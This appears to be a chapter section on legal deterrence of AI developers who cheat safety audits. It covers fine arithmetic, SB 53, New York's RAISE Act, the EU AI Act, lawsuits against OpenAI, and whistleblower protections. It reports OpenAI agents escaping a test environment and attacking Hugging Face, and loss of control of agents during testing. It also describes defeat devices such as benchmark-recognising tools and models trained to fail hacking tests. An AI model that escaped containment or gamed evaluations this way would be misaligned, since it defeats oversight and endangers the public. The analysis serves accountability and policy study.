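If nobody acts on an auditor's report that it could not verify a safeguard, the developer loses nothing by withholding the evidence. Legal penalties give such a report consequences. They can also deter cheating that no auditor would have found, if they are large enough to make up for the low chance of detection.

### The deterrence sum

Suppose a developer cares only about money. Let G be what it gains by cheating, p its chance of being caught, and F the penalty. Cheating pays if

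G > p × F,

so a penalty deters it only if F is at least G / p.

In the loan example, five canaries exposed the cheating bank about 2% of the time in an ordinary audit, and 37% of the time in an oblivious audit under the published formula. The fine therefore has to be 50 times the gain with the ordinary audit, but only about 2.7 times with the oblivious one. If the advice company stands to earn $2 million from misleading answers, those fines come to $100 million and $5.4 million. The company might manage to pay the smaller fine but almost certainly not the larger one, and once a fine would bankrupt a company, raising it further adds no deterrence. When detection is as poor as 2%, a regulator gains more from better tests than from higher fines.

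This calculation leaves out that the regulator, after detecting the cheating, still has to sue and win. If it sues in half the cases and wins 60% of those, a 37% chance of detection becomes an 11% chance of a fine, and the fine has to be about nine times the gain. The calculation also leaves out what the developer may lose beyond the fine. If the court also takes back the gain, the earlier multiples each fall by one, to 49 and 1.7. Lost sales, which regulators threatened in the Volkswagen case, can matter more than either the fine or the loss of the gain.

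The expected-penalty calculation also treats a company as a single person, although a manager who collects a bonus this year may have left before the company pays a penalty. Volkswagen's $2.8 billion criminal penalty was about $4,700 per affected car in the United States. A supervisor who put the chance of discovery at 2% would have expected a penalty of only about $95 per car, which is very little for a car the company couldn't otherwise sell.

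Very large fines are also dangerous when the evidence is weak. In the earlier example of 100 developers, about two thirds of those flagged by a fairly accurate test were honest. A fine of 50 times the supposed gain would ruin some of these honest developers and give the others a strong reason to hide incidents. Behavioural tests rarely provide evidence of intent, which a regulator should want before imposing such a fine.

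### Fines in California, New York and the European Union

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect at the start of 2026. The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Most of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

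These large developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. With each new model, they must publish summaries of their risk assessments under the framework, including the results. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days.

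The Act forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how the developer manages it. A large developer also may not mislead anyone about whether it is following its framework. The Act exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. Requiring both conditions helps against a hostile developer. If three engineers know that a guardrail is off, a spokesperson who says it is on may be sincere, but saying so without checking may have been unreasonable.

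A large developer that breaks these rules faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. That maximum is less than a day's revenue even for a company that only just counts as large, which takes in about $1.4 million a day. Amendments lowered the maximum from $10 million, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. The same amendments added the good-faith exception and allowed risk assessments to stay confidential when they cover models that developers use only internally. The Act also bars smaller developers of such models from lying about catastrophic risk, but it sets no fine for them.

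The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that New York was still considering its own law, the RAISE Act, when California passed SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027. Like SB 53, it requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and forbids false statements about them. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

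Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A provider can be fined for breaking its duties under the Act, giving the Commission incorrect or misleading information, or refusing access to a model that the Commission wants to evaluate. Negligence is enough, so the Commission doesn't have to prove intent. The Commission can also order a provider to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market, which could cost far more than the fine.

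The table applies the deterrence sum to one maximum fine under each law. The EU figures assume a company with a turnover of €10 billion.

| Law | Maximum fine | Largest gain it outweighs at a 2% chance | At a 37% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million | $20,000 | $370,000 |
| RAISE Act, first violation | $1 million | $20,000 | $370,000 |
| RAISE Act, later violations | $3 million | $60,000 | $1.1 million |
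| EU AI Act | €300 million | €6 million | €111 million |

The fines in the two American laws are too small to deter a leading developer on their own, because releasing a major model a week earlier could easily be worth more than $370,000. SB 53 doesn't say how to count violations, so a court might multiply the fine if a developer repeated a false statement many times. It also leaves other legal remedies in place, and a proven false statement about safety could help customers or investors who sue. Even so, SB 53 probably has more effect by putting promises on record than through its fines.

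### The dispute over OpenAI's risk tiers

The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, accused OpenAI in September 2026 of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year. In May, OpenAI had published the framework that the law requires, according to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). In it, OpenAI said it would assess each new model for four kinds of risk: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It would assign each model a tier from one to three in each category and add safeguards at higher tiers.

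OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. Their safety reports contained no tiers and no sections matching the four categories. OpenAI had instead assessed them under an older internal policy, its Preparedness Framework, and rated Astra "critical", the highest level, for cyber risk. Midas objected that the older policy has no assessment for loss of control. Two months earlier, OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face.

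OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance. It described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach and said the newer document explains how its practices align with particular legal requirements. This answer is reasonable for cyber risk, where OpenAI published a rating under another name, but much weaker for loss of control. If OpenAI assigned tiers for that risk and kept them private, it may have broken the duty to publish a summary of the results. If it never assigned them, it apparently didn't follow its own framework.

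Midas isn't neutral. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, was among the nonprofit leaders who had complained publicly a year earlier about OpenAI's tactics towards its critics (Fortune, 2025). But anybody can check OpenAI's published reports for the missing tiers, so the allegation depends little on Midas's fairness. The consequences would be small in any case, with a maximum fine of $3 million if each release counts as one violation, or $12 million if each missing category counts separately.

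Midas had made a similar accusation in February over a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. Midas and OpenAI disagreed about whether OpenAI's policy required extra safeguards for that model, and OpenAI said the policy's wording was ambiguous. Fortune (2026) reports that Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, had read the documents and disagreed. Midas argued that OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before the release. This is a sensible standard for a regulator, because otherwise a developer gains from writing vague promises.

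The state has said little about either accusation. In February the attorney general's department would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, according to the Fortune article. At the end of September it subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and said it was also monitoring the AI industry's compliance with California law (California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026)). The title page of the state's November complaint against OpenAI lists its unfair competition and public nuisance laws, but not SB 53.

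### Safety claims under consumer law

SB 53 wouldn't apply to the advice company, which is too small and whose product can't cause a catastrophe as the Act defines it, but consumer protection law would. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the main federal consumer protection law, has long treated a statement as deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something that matters to their decision. The FTC doesn't have to show that the company meant to deceive, and even a literally true statement can be deceptive. The advice company could therefore break the law by advertising "cryptographically proven safe advice", even if it had a genuine proof that its guardrail had run.

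The FTC is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible unfair or deceptive acts. It confirmed this to CBS News and ABC News on 30 September 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026). In October it demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic, as Curi reported in *Scoop* (2026). A source told Axios that each demand is more than 50 pages long and covers documents about security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026).

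The marketing materials matter because a deception case depends on comparing what a company told customers with what it knew. An outside auditor can usually see only the public statements. CBS reported that the FTC also plans to ask METR for information. METR may hold evidence that Anthropic removed from its public reports. The investigation is not a finding of wrongdoing. Even if the FTC proves deception, it usually can't fine a company for a first offence under the general law. Instead, it obtains an order and can then fine the company for breaking it.

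State laws are often tougher. On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho and Montana separately sued OpenAI. They accuse the company of misleading consumers about ChatGPT's safety and not properly disclosing known risks, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). The states want civil penalties, damages and changes to the product. Some also want to restrict self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that they are aligned with human values, which would put the burden of proof on the developer.

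OpenAI answered that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them, and that it wants policies for the whole industry and "not just one company" (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). These protections only partly answer the lawsuit, because the states say that ChatGPT still gave dangerous medical advice and encouraged some users to harm themselves. But a protection that sometimes fails doesn't make every statement about it deceptive, and much depends on how strong the promise was.

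Florida's suit, filed in June, cites both vague and specific safety claims. According to PPC Land, the complaint quotes OpenAI's statement that safety is "core to our mission" and an advertisement telling parents that "always-on teen safety protections" are built into ChatGPT. Courts often dismiss vague statements like the first as puffery, meaning praise that no reasonable customer would rely on. The advertisement is much easier to test, because an investigator can find out whether the protections exist, whether they run for every teenager, and whether anybody at the company knew of times when they didn't.

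Companies can also be sued for omissions. Kentucky alleges that the companion chatbot service Character.AI called itself safe for minors and failed to disclose that its chatbots could assure children they were real (Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*). Kentucky also wants the company to give up its profits, which would directly reduce the gain in the deterrence calculation.

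California's suit comes closest to accusing a developer of misrepresenting a safeguard. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the attorney general's office alleges that OpenAI assured the public it monitored its experimental models closely and tested them in secure environments, but failed to follow its own policies and missed signs that agents had escaped in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack. The office also says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but has refused to give details of all the incidents.

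OpenAI's spokesperson said that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that the company has engaged constructively with the state (Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). If other labs have the same problem, OpenAI can fairly object to being singled out, but that doesn't make its assurance about monitoring true. The complaint alleges that OpenAI overstated a weak safeguard, which would be closer to negligence or opportunism than to building a defeat device.

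None of these cases has settled whether a safety claim can count as a deceptive claim about an AI system, although nothing in the FTC's test suggests that it can't. The state cases allege dangerous design and missing warnings as well as false statements, so a state could win on design or warnings without a court deciding whether any particular safety claim was deceptive.

### What an insider can reveal

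A whistleblower can explain a gap that a behavioural test can only measure, as a Volkswagen employee did. A large fine may depend on that explanation. An insider may know that the developer trained a model to fail a hacking test, gave customers who never asked for proof a second copy of the agent without a guardrail, or commissioned five audits and published only one.

Insiders can be wrong. An engineer may see that somebody raised a blocking threshold without knowing that another team had asked for the change after many false alarms, and a dismissed employee may have a grudge. An investigator should ask for details they can confirm independently, such as the date of a change, the name of a file, or the kind of account that gets the unguarded agent. A tester can then check that kind of account directly, so a single tip can raise a search's chance of success from 2% to nearly certain.

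SB 53 protects "covered employees", whose jobs involve assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer may not punish them for reporting a violation of the Act, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, if they had reasonable cause to believe what they reported, even if they were mistaken. If an employee shows that the report probably contributed to a dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

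The people who know most about a defeat device may not be covered employees. A fine-tuning engineer or a salesperson might know what a change was for without being responsible for safety incidents. The Act leaves California's general whistleblower law in place for other employees who report violations. Contractors lost the Act's protection during the legislative process, even though developers could give them much of the sensitive work.

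The list of people to whom a covered employee can safely report is also short. It includes the attorney general, federal authorities, the employee's superiors, and colleagues with authority to investigate, but not journalists or outside auditors. An Anthropic employee who gave a METR evaluator confidential evidence of a violation couldn't rely on this part of the Act, even if the evaluator worked in the same office and was best placed to check the evidence. Lawmakers could fix this by adding accredited auditors to the list.

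Other protections are broader. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act. They protect contractors and, in some circumstances, people who go to the press. In the United States, Senator Chuck Grassley's proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect contractors and stop companies from using employment contracts to waive the protection.

### Confidentiality agreements and small teams

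Confidentiality agreements discourage reports even when they are unenforceable, because few employees want to test them in court. SB 53 forbids any contract that stops a covered employee from making a protected report, and it requires developers to tell these employees their rights. An agreement can still stop them from telling a customer or a reporter. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. It dropped the practice after press reports and said it had never taken anybody's shares.

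Informal pressure is harder for a law to remove. In October 2025, Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, publicly criticised the company's treatment of a small nonprofit. He called his comment "possibly a risk to my whole career", though he said only that the episode "doesn't seem great" (Fortune). Reporting a crime that could reduce the value of colleagues' shares would take much more courage.

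Rewards could encourage whistleblowers to come forward. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays them 10% to 30% of the money it collects in cases above $1 million. SB 53 offers no reward, and a percentage of its fines would be a weak incentive. Thirty percent of the $1 million maximum fine is $300,000, which may be less than a senior AI engineer earns in a year.

The chance that someone reports the cheating depends more on how many people know about it than on almost anything else. Suppose each person who knows has an independent 1% chance of reporting it, and tests have a separate 2% chance of detecting it.

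| People who know | Chance that somebody reports | Chance of detection by report or test | Fine needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.9% | 6.8% | About 15 times the gain |
| 50 | 39.5% | 40.7% | About 2.5 times the gain |

The 1% is invented, and colleagues don't decide independently. If they share a bonus or all expect somebody else to speak up, a larger team adds less than the table suggests. But the table still shows why a hostile developer would keep the informed team small and divide the work. One engineer could build a tool that recognises benchmark questions, supposedly for quality control, and another could build a switch between two models to save money, and neither would have anything to report. An anonymous channel would also be little help to a team of five, because the managers can easily guess who used it.

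An auditor can make such secrecy harder by requiring people from different teams to sign off on each change to a safeguard, so that more people have to know or lie. Separate interviews with the engineers who built each part may also reveal innocent explanations that contradict each other.

### When liability leads firms to promise less

A law against false statements punishes a developer for claiming to do more than it does, so the easiest way to comply may be to claim less. The advice company could replace "a guardrail checks every answer" with "we take accuracy seriously" without making its customers any safer.

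SB 53 partly prevents this by requiring large developers to publish a framework, but they choose most of its content. "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are," Johnston told Fortune (Forlini). A developer that weakens its framework has to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but doesn't have to warn anybody beforehand or follow the old version in the meantime. If a court ruled against OpenAI over the missing tiers, OpenAI could start assigning them, or it could delete them from the framework and justify this by saying that the Preparedness Framework already covers the serious risks.

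The recent lawsuits can't have caused the retreat from safety pledges that the Future of Life Institute described. Its warning, which KQED mentioned in its report on the Hugging Face attack, came months before the eight states and California sued. SB 53 was already in force and may have contributed, but competition is a simpler explanation. Competition may also be why a developer would welcome some rules. Fortune (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI asked California to add requirements to SB 53 in order to raise the bar "across the industry".

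There is a good argument that losing some promises is acceptable. A promise that a developer can break without penalty gives a buyer little information, and a false one is worse than silence because people rely on it. If liability removes the promises that developers never meant to keep, the remaining ones become more informative. An honest competitor of the advice company could advertise that its guardrail checks every answer, and customers would have more reason to believe it because the company would be penalized for lying. This works only if customers notice which company has stopped making the claim, and few savers read terms of service closely enough to notice.

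The strongest objection to false-statement penalties is that they may discourage candour about risk. Detailed test results give a hostile lawyer more statements to challenge than a single reassuring page does, but they are also far more useful to an auditor. The good-faith exception in SB 53 protects honest errors in such reports. Regulators could go further by treating forecasts more leniently than statements of fact. An honest developer can be wrong in expecting a guardrail to catch most misleading answers, but it can check whether the guardrail was running on 3 March before saying so.

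Mandatory questions are a better remedy than encouraging companies to volunteer promises. A regulator could require the advice company to report each quarter what share of its answers went through the guardrail, how many were blocked, and the dates on which anyone changed the guardrail's settings. The company couldn't avoid liability by being vague, and leaving out an answer would itself be a violation. It could still answer truthfully that its guardrail blocks almost nothing, so the regulator would also need a limit on misleading answers.
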